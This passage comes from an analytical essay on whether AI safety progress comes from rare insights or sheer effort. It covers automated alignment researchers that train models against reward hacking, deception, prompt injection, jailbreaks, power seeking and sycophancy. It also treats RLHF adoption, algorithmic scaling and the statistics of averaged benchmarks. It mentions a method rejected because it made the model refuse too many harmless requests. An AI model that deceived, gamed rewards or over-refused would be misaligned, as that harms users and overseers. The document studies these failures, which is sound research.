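Chen and colleagues ran a broader study, setting five AARs, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour with public benchmarks. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the published research. Each AAR then read the survey and the other AARs' results, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours or until progress stalled. The AARs could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

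The study's main chart has a panel for each failure. The table gives the number of attempts in each panel, the final height of the best-so-far curve, and the number of records that the 1/n rule predicts. (The panels show 1,660 attempts in all, slightly more than the 1,601 methods that the authors analyse elsewhere.)

| Failure | Attempts | Headroom closed | Records expected under the 1/n rule |
|---|---|---|---|
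| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 44 | 96% | 4.4 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in documents) | 151 | 79% | 5.6 |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 5.6 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 5.7 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 5.9 |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 5.7 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 5.9 |
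| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 5.8 |
| Sycophancy (caving in to the user's opinion) | 221 | 26% | 6.0 |

Chen and colleagues write that the scores climb steadily, though they also describe some of the curves as staircases. They don't report how many records each run set. The total across all ten runs would be useful, because it is much more informative than the count from any one run. The 1/n rule predicts a total of about 56 records, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 13, so a total of 80 would be good evidence that the AARs learned from earlier attempts. The prediction is slightly too high, because methods that failed the check on general abilities can't set a record.

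The timing of progress looks much like that of blind search. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. If 150 attempts are equally promising, 76% of the expected records (new best scores) fall in the first quarter. If scores also follow an exponential distribution, the expected best score at that point is 76% of its expected final value. Other distributions would give other figures, so the match may be a coincidence.

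There is better evidence that the AARs did learn. Later methods scored higher than earlier ones, which wouldn't happen if every attempt were equally promising. In a single sycophancy run where the AARs couldn't see one another's results, they closed 17.1% of the headroom in 150 attempts, compared with 23.3% when they could. The curves therefore probably rose both because agents improved on one another's work and because they had many tries.

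Chen and colleagues also ran two longer experiments in which twelve AARs worked for seven days, or about 2,000 agent-hours, on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The models were larger, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An AI auditor scored each version by holding 548 adversarial conversations with it. The table shows the best valid score so far under the modified formula.

| Time | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
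|---|---|---|
| First 2 hours | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| End of day 1 | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| By day 3 | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| Day 7 | 21.6% | 38.7% |

The work on the 72-billion-parameter model ended with 80 hours and 112 submissions in which nothing beat the record. The 1/n rule makes a plateau this long unsurprising. If all 227 submissions were equally promising, the best one would fall among the first 115 about half the time. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that the search had run out of ideas, and it is no evidence that the next improvement needs a genius.

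The rules for valid methods also affected the height of the curves. One submission for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48%, more than twice the official best, but the researchers' checks excluded it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions for that model, 69 failed for this reason. With a looser rule, the same research would have produced a much steeper curve.

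### AARs against human researchers

To compare the AARs with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write down a training method. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and Chen's team implemented all of them.

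The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the AARs' best method closed 82% of the headroom, while six human ideas closed 20% on average, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. But that compares the best of 163 attempts with the average of six. The AARs' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea.

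The AARs' seven victories are less impressive given how many more attempts they made. If every human idea had been as promising as every AAR attempt, the AARs would still have had the best result on deception 96% of the time, because they made 163 of the 169 attempts. They would have won on all seven failures 77% of the time.

The time the AARs needed suggests that the human ideas were better on average. The AARs took 9.7 hours to beat the best of six human ideas on deception and 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven on jailbreaks. If they spread their attempts evenly over the maximum of 48 hours, they had made about 33 and 46 attempts by then. Had the AAR and human ideas been equally promising, the AARs would have had an even chance of beating the best human idea after only six and seven attempts. The human ideas would have had roughly a one in seven chance of staying ahead as long as they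 did in each case. This is weak evidence, because the AARs may not have worked at an even pace, but it is consistent with one human idea being as likely to produce the best result as several early AAR attempts combined.

A 48-hour run with five AARs cost $960, not counting the GPUs, while a single human idea that took eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Noise also inflates the AARs' best scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

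Noise can't explain all of the progress. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AARs never saw, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This generalisation depended on having several benchmarks to optimise. When one team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the headroom there, but it closed only 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). The steps in one benchmark's curve can therefore come entirely from tricks that don't work on other benchmarks.

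Another experiment tested whether human ideas help as starting points. Thirty runs began with a human idea and 30 without, and the two groups performed about equally well. On jailbreaks, a team of five AARs given five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human ideas finished highest on average. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. The difference may be that the August AARs began with a shared literature survey and so already had plenty of directions to choose from.

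In a more realistic test from the August study, the AAR, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The AAR was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only ten failures. Even so, the result is a better sign for practical use than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4.

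### Were the AARs living off earlier insights?

Supporters of the genius-insight model can accept all these curves and argue that the AARs were using up insights other people had already had. On sycophancy, 98% of the AARs' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly a well-known technique from 2023 that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks, the AARs combined ordinary safety training with a published method for editing the internal signal that makes a model refuse.

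The literature survey may also have helped, but the evidence is suggestive at best. In sycophancy runs without internet access, AARs with the survey closed 29.4% of the headroom and those without it closed 20.7%. But Chen and colleagues did only one run of each kind, and repeated runs of the same kind differed by more than this. The standard set-up, which had both the survey and the internet, closed 23.3%.

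A further experiment on sycophancy provides stronger support. It restricted the methods that the AARs could use and compared the results with those of the unrestricted run. Fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate example answers. Self-distillation means training it to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself.

| What the AARs could use | Best after 150 attempts | Best in the whole run |
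|---|---|---|
| Any method | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuning and self-distillation, any data | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuning only, public data | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning only, any data | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The AARs in the bottom row made the most attempts and still finished last. Adding self-distillation raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7%, which extra searching had not done. Part of the difference comes from the use of a geometric mean, which a low result on one benchmark pulls down. Fine-tuning alone closed only about 1% of the gap on the hardest benchmark, and this kept the total low even though another benchmark improved by about 40%. With self-distillation, 13% of the gap on the hardest benchmark was closed.

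The genius-insight model predicts this result if the missing technique is a rare insight. But self-distillation was already in the literature, and when the AARs were free to use it, 84% of their valid methods did. The experiment shows that volume is a poor substitute for a missing technique, but not that finding the technique required rare insight. It also covers only one failure, one small model and one run per row.

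Agents behave similarly in other sciences. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting forest carbon to designing RNA. Each agent had 12 hours and eight GPUs. On each benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result, and the best agent improved results by 10.4% on average.

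Almost all the gains came from standard engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or making models larger. On one task, finding cones in images of Mars, an agent raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing one existing object detector with another. This would be a large step with a clear cause on a chart, but the agent produced it by picking a known tool that suited the task.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the agents soon narrowed their search to small adjustments. When the researchers added simple instructions for generating ideas, managing experiments and regularly reviewing progress, the best agent's average gain rose to 20.1%, and its ideas became more varied and more relevant to the science. The lack of insight therefore came partly from how the agents worked. The agents also ran on older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so these results are weak evidence about what AI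 can do by late 2026.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that AARs can be more original when they have to be. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough. The winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In the separate audit, the more novel power-seeking method was much safer than the conventional one, but the novel sycophancy method was worse. This suggests that AARs usually rely on published techniques partly out of habit, although originality didn't reliably produce better methods.

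Human researchers also depend on earlier work. On deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method both centered on training the model to give the answers it gives when nobody is pressuring it to lie, and both cited an earlier paper on this kind of consistency training. Rejecting the AARs' progress as evidence for volume because it builds on published ideas would mean rejecting most human progress too.

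The dispute then becomes how researchers found the published techniques. If each one took a rare mind to find, AARs will make rapid progress until they have used up the published techniques, then slow down. If the techniques came from many people trying many things, AARs should be able to find new ones themselves. Runs of two to seven days can't distinguish these possibilities, because both models predict quick early gains followed by a plateau.

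## Can a single breakthrough produce a gradual curve?

One idea can produce a gradual curve in at least two ways. Developers may take years to adopt it, so the average over all systems improves slowly even though each system improves abruptly when its developer adopts the idea. Or the idea may help only a little at first and more as models grow. Either way, the curve would look like the result of steady effort.

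### Slow adoption

Suppose an idea immediately lowers the attack success rate of any chatbot that uses it by s points. If a share F of the chatbots in use have adopted it, the field average has fallen by s × F. The average therefore follows the adoption curve, which is usually S-shaped. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

K is the share that eventually adopts, m is the date when adoption reaches half of K, and b is the speed of adoption. If everyone eventually adopts, the odds of adoption, F/(1 − F), grow by a factor of e^b each year. Going from 10% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81. For that to happen in four years, the odds have to triple every year, so b is about 1.1.

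The table applies this to an idea that cuts each adopter's attack success rate from 40% to 20%.

| Year | Share that has adopted | Field average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 39% |
| 1 | 10% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 22% |
| 6 | 96% | 21% |

Each chatbot in this example improves in a single day, dropping by 20 points, but the average takes four years to fall most of that distance.

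If a new idea of equal value arrives every two years and each spreads at this speed, the S-curves overlap and add up to a nearly straight line. The average falls by s/2 points a year, and the pace stays within about half a percent of that. With four years between ideas, the pace varies between 0.2s and 0.3s points a year. With eight years, the chart shows separate waves with near-standstills between them.

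The curve is smoothest when ideas arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, still once every two years on average, the standard deviation of the pace of progress is about 60% of its mean. The chart then shows faster and slower periods that last a few years, but no steps.

### How long adoption takes

In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic study of adoption, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of US corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reports that the curves covered 132 districts in 31 states and explained more than 90% of the variation in every district.

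Hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, and this advantage hardly varied by region. Yet the gain took decades to reach the whole country. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traces the modern breeding method back to at least 1918. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that level until after 1948. In the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because hybrids did not pay on poor land. Similarly, if some developers never found a safety technique worthwhile, the field average would never show its full benefit.

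Part of the delay came from farmers who doubted the new seed, and almost nobody used it for their whole corn crop the first time. But Griliches points out that no single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality. They started where they expected the largest profits. The public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began early, which helped hybrids spread north faster than south.

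This makes it harder to test Chapter 2's predictions by checking whether progress speeds up when effort grows. Corn yields improved sooner where breeders worked harder, as the volume-driven model would predict, but the breeders were all applying a method somebody had already invented. A field average can therefore respond to effort even if the whole improvement comes from one idea.

Other technologies spread at very different speeds. Stokey describes a 1961 study by Edwin Mansfield of 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, it took 7.8 years for half of the large firms to adopt an innovation, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years. Tractors went on sale in 1910 and spread mainly between 1920 and 1960. They also became better and cheaper over that period, so the growing benefit to farms came from both the spread of one idea and many small improvements to it.

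Economists and sociologists have long disagreed about what sets the pace of adoption. Skinner and Staiger's *Technology Adoption* contrasts Griliches's emphasis on profit with a sociological tradition that emphasises organisations and informal networks. Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) includes imitation explicitly. It puts the chance that a remaining buyer makes a first purchase in a given year at roughly p + qF, where p measures independent interest, q measures imitation, and F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. With typical values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, adoption takes about nine and a half years to go from 10% to 90%.

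AI developers may be faster. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that makers of cheaper open models have often matched the capabilities of expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. But customers may not demand a safety technique as strongly as they demand capability.

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test case because it has a well-known founding paper and most major developers eventually adopted it. In RLHF, people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the system to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

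Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors spent between half an hour and five hours per task comparing clips that lasted one or two seconds. The agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

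The table shows how the idea spread from there into general use. It is based mostly on the history in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has built several open models with the method.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | RLHF works on games and simulated robots |
| 2019 | Researchers first apply it to language models |
| 2020 | It improves summaries of text |
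| January 2022 | OpenAI makes its InstructGPT models the default for developers |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, trained with nearly the same method |
| May 2023 | A simpler alternative appears, direct preference optimisation (DPO) |
| Autumn 2023 | The first influential open models trained with DPO appear |
| Late 2023 | Some form of preference training is a basic requirement for a good model |

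The idea therefore took four and a half years to reach a major product and more than six to become standard. The starting date is also debatable, because Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a long line of earlier work, say they follow the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, and describe their main contribution as scaling it up.

At OpenAI, the change looked like a step. OpenAI announced InstructGPT as the new default on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and Axios reported it the same day in *An AI to follow instructions*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model it was built from. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT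 also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on bias.

RLHF produced only part of this step. OpenAI had first trained the models to imitate answers written by people, and it employed 40 contractors to write and rank examples. But human judges preferred InstructGPT to a version with only the imitation training 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Learning from preferences therefore accounted for a good part of the improvement in how much people liked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues don't break down the fall in made-up information this way in their main findings.

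Other developers followed at different times. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that groups building open models could not afford the preference data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. DPO removed some of the complexity, but it had little visible effect for months, until researchers found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). An average over all chatbots in 2022 and 2023 would have blended these separate adoptions into a gradual slope.

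The dates fit both models. Supporters of the genius-insight model can say that one idea transformed the field and took years to spread, while those of the volume-driven model can reply that the idea would have stayed confined to Atari games without the ordinary work done in those years. The dates also show that the idea behind a step may be much older than the step, so anyone who looks for a paper published shortly before it could credit the wrong one.

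### Lining up the developers

Plotting each developer's curve separately can show a step that the average hides. In this invented example, four companies adopt the same idea a year apart.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
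| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average falls in a straight line. If an analyst instead counts time from each company's own adoption date, all four curves drop from 40% to 20% at that date. Four companies that each improved by 5 points a year would produce the same average, but no choice of dates would turn their curves into steps. Griliches aligned curves in a similar way, dating each district's curve from the year its farmers reached 10% adoption.

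The frontier shows the step sooner than the average does, because it falls to 20% as soon as Company A adopts the idea, so it is worth checking first. But it shows the step only if an early adopter is already among the safest developers. If a company with an attack success rate of 60% adopts the idea first and improves to 40%, the frontier does not move.

The main difficulty in lining up curves is finding the adoption dates. Lambert notes that developers of the most complex models no longer publish full details of their training. Inferring the date from the metric, by picking the release with the largest improvement, would create a step out of noise. If a company makes eleven equally safe releases and the difference between neighbouring scores has a standard error of 3 points, the largest apparent improvement will average 4 or 5 points. Lining up many companies' curves on those releases would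 produce a convincing but meaningless drop. The dates have to come from a source other than the scores, such as a technical report or a former employee.

Even when the adoption date is correct, the change that follows may not be due to the idea alone, because companies often introduce a new technique together with a new model, more data and other changes. A company may also try the technique on one product first, as farmers tried hybrid corn on a few acres, which would make even its own curve gradual. And the first to adopt may be those with the most to gain. Corn farmers on the best land adopted hybrids earliest, and the same percentage improvement gave them more extra bushels per acre. The improvement measured in early adopters could therefore be larger than what the rest of the field will get.

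### Ideas that gain value with scale

An idea can also produce a slope after everyone has adopted it, if its value grows with the size of the model. The best evidence comes from AI capabilities. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published results. A tenfold efficiency gain means that a new training method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute (arithmetic operations). Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which amounts to a gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

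Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most components mattered little:

- Normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, gave a 1.87-fold gain when it came before each layer's main calculation instead of after it.
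- A modern optimiser gave 1.67-fold.
- A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold.
- A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17-fold.
- The schedule for changing the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Four later improvements to the transformer would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate effects multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. Ablations used to divide up credit for a safety improvement could mislead in the same way.

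Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain. They included the move to transformers from LSTMs, the earlier standard network for text. Adding published estimates for three untested changes brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and subtracted 1.9 as the part that no model could remove. The remainder followed a power law:

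loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and α determines how quickly more compute improves the model. α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. An early-style transformer had an α of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed it.

The transformer's advantage grows with scale because the slopes differ. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the fitted lines gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models and several hundred-fold at the scale of 2023 models.

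The second idea that depends on scale is a better way to divide compute between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this rule using published formulas.

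The table shows how they account for progress up to 2023. The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms.

| Source | Efficiency gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the total. This favours the genius-insight model's claim that a few large contributions dominate, but it is weak evidence about whether those contributions took rare ability. The rebalancing corrected flawed advice from 2020, which later researchers traced partly to experiments on models that were too small and to leaving some parameters out of the count. Careful ordinary work can find errors like these.

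### Why two ideas can look like a smooth exponential

Suppose an idea's advantage equals k × C^g, where C is compute and k and g are constants. If compute grows by a constant factor every year, the advantage also grows by a constant factor, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With a g of 0.35, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 64% a year, even if nobody has another idea.

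Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the apparent steadiness of algorithmic progress may come from regular spending on compute, not a regular supply of new ideas. Such a curve would be a power law when plotted against money spent. The volume-driven model predicts the same form, even though the money would have bought larger training runs rather than more research.

The transformer should still have left a step, since it already gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 scale. The gain's growth with scale explains only the rise after that. Gradual adoption, noisy data or the method of analysis could have hidden the step. Ho and colleagues fitted a model in which algorithms improve at a constant exponential rate, but versions in which the effect of scale could change predicted new data almost as well. Their data therefore fit a smooth trend but don't show that progress was smooth.

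The measured rate also depends on what the analyst compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The table starts from an invented 100-fold advantage over LSTMs and applies their growth rates.

| Year | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage over an ordinary transformer |
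|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 433-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 706-fold | 2-fold |

Algorithms improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Both columns describe the same models, and nobody invents anything during the four years.

These findings rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures assume that the fitted lines continue to roughly 100,000 times more compute. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, although the two ideas still account for most of it. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the difference. The rebalancing figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody knows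 whether they did.

Even so, the experiments are direct evidence that one idea's value can grow with scale. But they concern the compute needed to predict text, and the researchers explicitly exclude methods such as constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

### Do safety techniques gain value with scale?

A safety technique of this kind would produce a bend in the curve instead of a step. In the invented example below, compute (C) grows fourfold a year, and the attack success rate falls as C^(−0.05) with existing methods and as C^(−0.2) with the new technique.

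| Year | Existing methods | New technique | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 28% | 10% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.5% | 8 |
| 15 | 14% | 0.6% | 23 |

An ablation in year 0 would show that the technique has no effect. In year 15, removing it would make attacks 23 times as likely to succeed. But the gap in percentage points shrinks from 18 in year 5 to about 14 in year 15, because neither rate can fall below zero. Over those ten years, the technique therefore seems to gain value on a logarithmic scale and lose value on an ordinary one.

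Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this point. The gap between developers with fast-growing compute budgets and those with fixed budgets eventually closes on any metric with an upper limit, but persists on some metrics without one. They apply this to misalignment by multiplying the rate of bad behaviour by the harm each incident does, which may grow as models become more capable. A safety technique could improve its benchmark score every year by cutting the rate by 10%, but if the harm per incident doubled each year, expected harm would still rise by 80% a year.

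The evidence on real safety techniques is thin. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
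| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Written feedback was nearly useless for the small models and fairly useful for the largest. But this was one narrow task, which measures whether a model can use a correction, not whether it behaves more safely afterwards. Newer small models may be far more capable than those of 2022, so the size at which written feedback starts to help has probably changed.

RLHF is a less clear case. Lambert writes that it needs a strong starting model to work well, which suggests that its value depends on capability. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found large benefits at the smallest size they tried. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. RLHF was therefore already valuable in small models, but this result doesn't show whether its value grew with model size.

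The experiments with automated researchers do not answer the question either. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but that range is too narrow to show much growth in a method's advantage. Even the technique in the invented example would improve its relative advantage by only about 26% over a 4.7-fold increase in compute. In Wen and colleagues' study, a method that did well on small models had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4, so a method's value can also shrink with scale.

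If some safety ideas work only at scale, AARs as usually run would tend to miss them, because an AAR tries a method on a small model and moves on if the score does not improve. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations might even reduce performance at small scale and help only at large scale. Finding such a safety technique would take either expensive experiments on large models or a good theory of why it should work there.

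## Does adding up many subproblems hide the jumps?

Safety scores often combine many results into one number. A company might average its chatbot's scores for honesty, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and so on. The average can rise smoothly even if every score improves in jumps, because the jumps happen at different times and each one moves the average only slightly.

### Why an average looks smooth

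Suppose a score averages the attack success rates on 100 subproblems. Progress on each comes in jumps that cut its rate by 5 points, with four jumps expected over four years. If the jumps happen at random times, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the expected number, or two. The standard deviation of each subproblem's progress is therefore 50% of its mean.

For the average of N independent subproblems with m expected jumps each, the relative spread is

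1/√(m × N)

With 100 subproblems, that is 5%. The average falls by 20 points over four years, give or take 1 point, in about 400 steps of 0.05 points each. Ordinary tests could not detect steps that small.

| Independent subproblems | Spread of four years' progress | Spread of one year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 32% |
| 25 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |

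The last column matters because people look for jumps between neighbouring points on a chart. An average of ten subproblems looks fairly smooth over four years, but its progress in any one year still varies by about a third.

A spread of 50% is realistic for a single technology. In the cost records that Farmer and Lafond analysed, technologies that improved faster also had larger random yearly shocks, roughly 2 percentage points plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. A technology that improves by 10% a year would have yearly shocks of about 9.6%. If these are independent from year to year, the spread of its progress over four years is 48% of the mean.

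Real jumps may also be less regular than the formula assumes. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied new records on 6,700 tasks, including AI benchmarks, data science competitions, superconductors and Formula 1 racing. Records came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take. As a result, the variance in the number of records grew roughly with the square of the mean. If jumps were independent, the variance would be no larger than the mean.

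Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a model in which people occasionally try something completely new and otherwise improve one component of the best existing solution at a time. Each success moves the search to a new component, where further improvements are easier to find. Differences in difficulty between tasks might also produce some of this pattern. Either way, waiting for more jumps does little to smooth progress on a single task. Averaging over independent tasks still smooths progress, but the spread for each task is larger to begin with. If the spread for one task is 100%, the spread for the average of 100 independent tasks is 10%.

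### The argument applied to AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that large jumps in general AI capabilities are unlikely. When many people work hard to improve something, they split the work into subproblems. If progress on one subproblem can substitute for progress on another, the total is a sum of partly independent contributions, so its variance shrinks. If the system needs progress on all of them, a breakthrough on one achieves little because the others still limit the system. The exception is a paradigm shift so large that it creates a whole new set of subproblems.

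Its evidence includes benchmarks for language models. Gadre and colleagues, whom it cites, predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. Scores on individual tasks are often much less predictable. Averaging should produce this pattern, but a shared factor could too. Ruan and colleagues, also cited there, found that a single factor resembling general competence rises smoothly with compute across many model families. If all the tasks depend on this factor, their average will be smooth even if there are no independent jumps to cancel out.

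*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also predicts smooth capability gains only relative to compute, data and research effort. It allows for very sudden gains in calendar time if AI speeds up the research.

A smooth composite score is poor evidence for the volume-driven model, because the genius-insight model predicts the same curve if there are enough independent subproblems. But a composite score is better than any single subproblem for testing whether effort matters. In Chapter 2's example, a field with twice the staff of another still had a 27% chance of making no more jumps than the smaller field in four years. If both fields work on ten such subproblems, the larger can expect 40 jumps and the smaller 20, and that chance falls below 1%.

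### When jumps survive averaging

The calculation so far assumes that all jumps are the same size. Moderate variation in size makes little difference. If jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, the spread for 100 subproblems rises only from 5% to 7%. Heavy-tailed sizes can increase the spread much more.

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) calculates how much the ups and downs of individual firms move a whole economy. In an economy of a million equal firms, each fluctuating independently by 12% a year, the changes would nearly cancel out, and total output would fluctuate by 0.012%. But real economies contain a few enormous firms. Using the distribution of US sales in 2008, Gabaix estimated that such shocks would move the productivity of the whole economy by 0.63% a year, about 50 times as much.

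He proved that if firm sizes follow a power law with an exponent ζ between 1 and 2, the relative spread shrinks in proportion to N^(−(1 − 1/ζ)), which is slower than the usual 1/√N. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The same rule applies to a sum of jumps whose sizes follow such a distribution. (Their standard deviation is infinite, so "spread" here means the typical width of the distribution.)

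| Tail exponent of jump sizes | Spread that remains after averaging 100 subproblems | Subproblems needed to cut the spread to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 10% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 1,000,000 |

When the exponent is below 1, averaging doesn't hide the jumps, because the largest jump makes up a substantial share of the total however many subproblems there are. With an exponent of 0.5, the total is on average about twice the largest jump.

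Returns from innovation seem to fall in the range where averaging works badly. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top tenth of each sample accounted for 48% to 93% of the total returns. In an exact Pareto distribution, those shares correspond to exponents of about 1.47 and 1.03. Averaging 100 such projects would leave 23% to 86% of a single project's spread. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a large portfolio of projects can't remove most of the risk.

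Those are financial returns, though, and many safety metrics can't jump that far. An attack success rate must be between 0% and 100%, so in an unweighted average of 100 such rates, completely solving one subproblem lowers the score by at most 1 percentage point. Heavy tails matter more for measures without such a limit, such as expected harm or the number of attempts an attacker needs.

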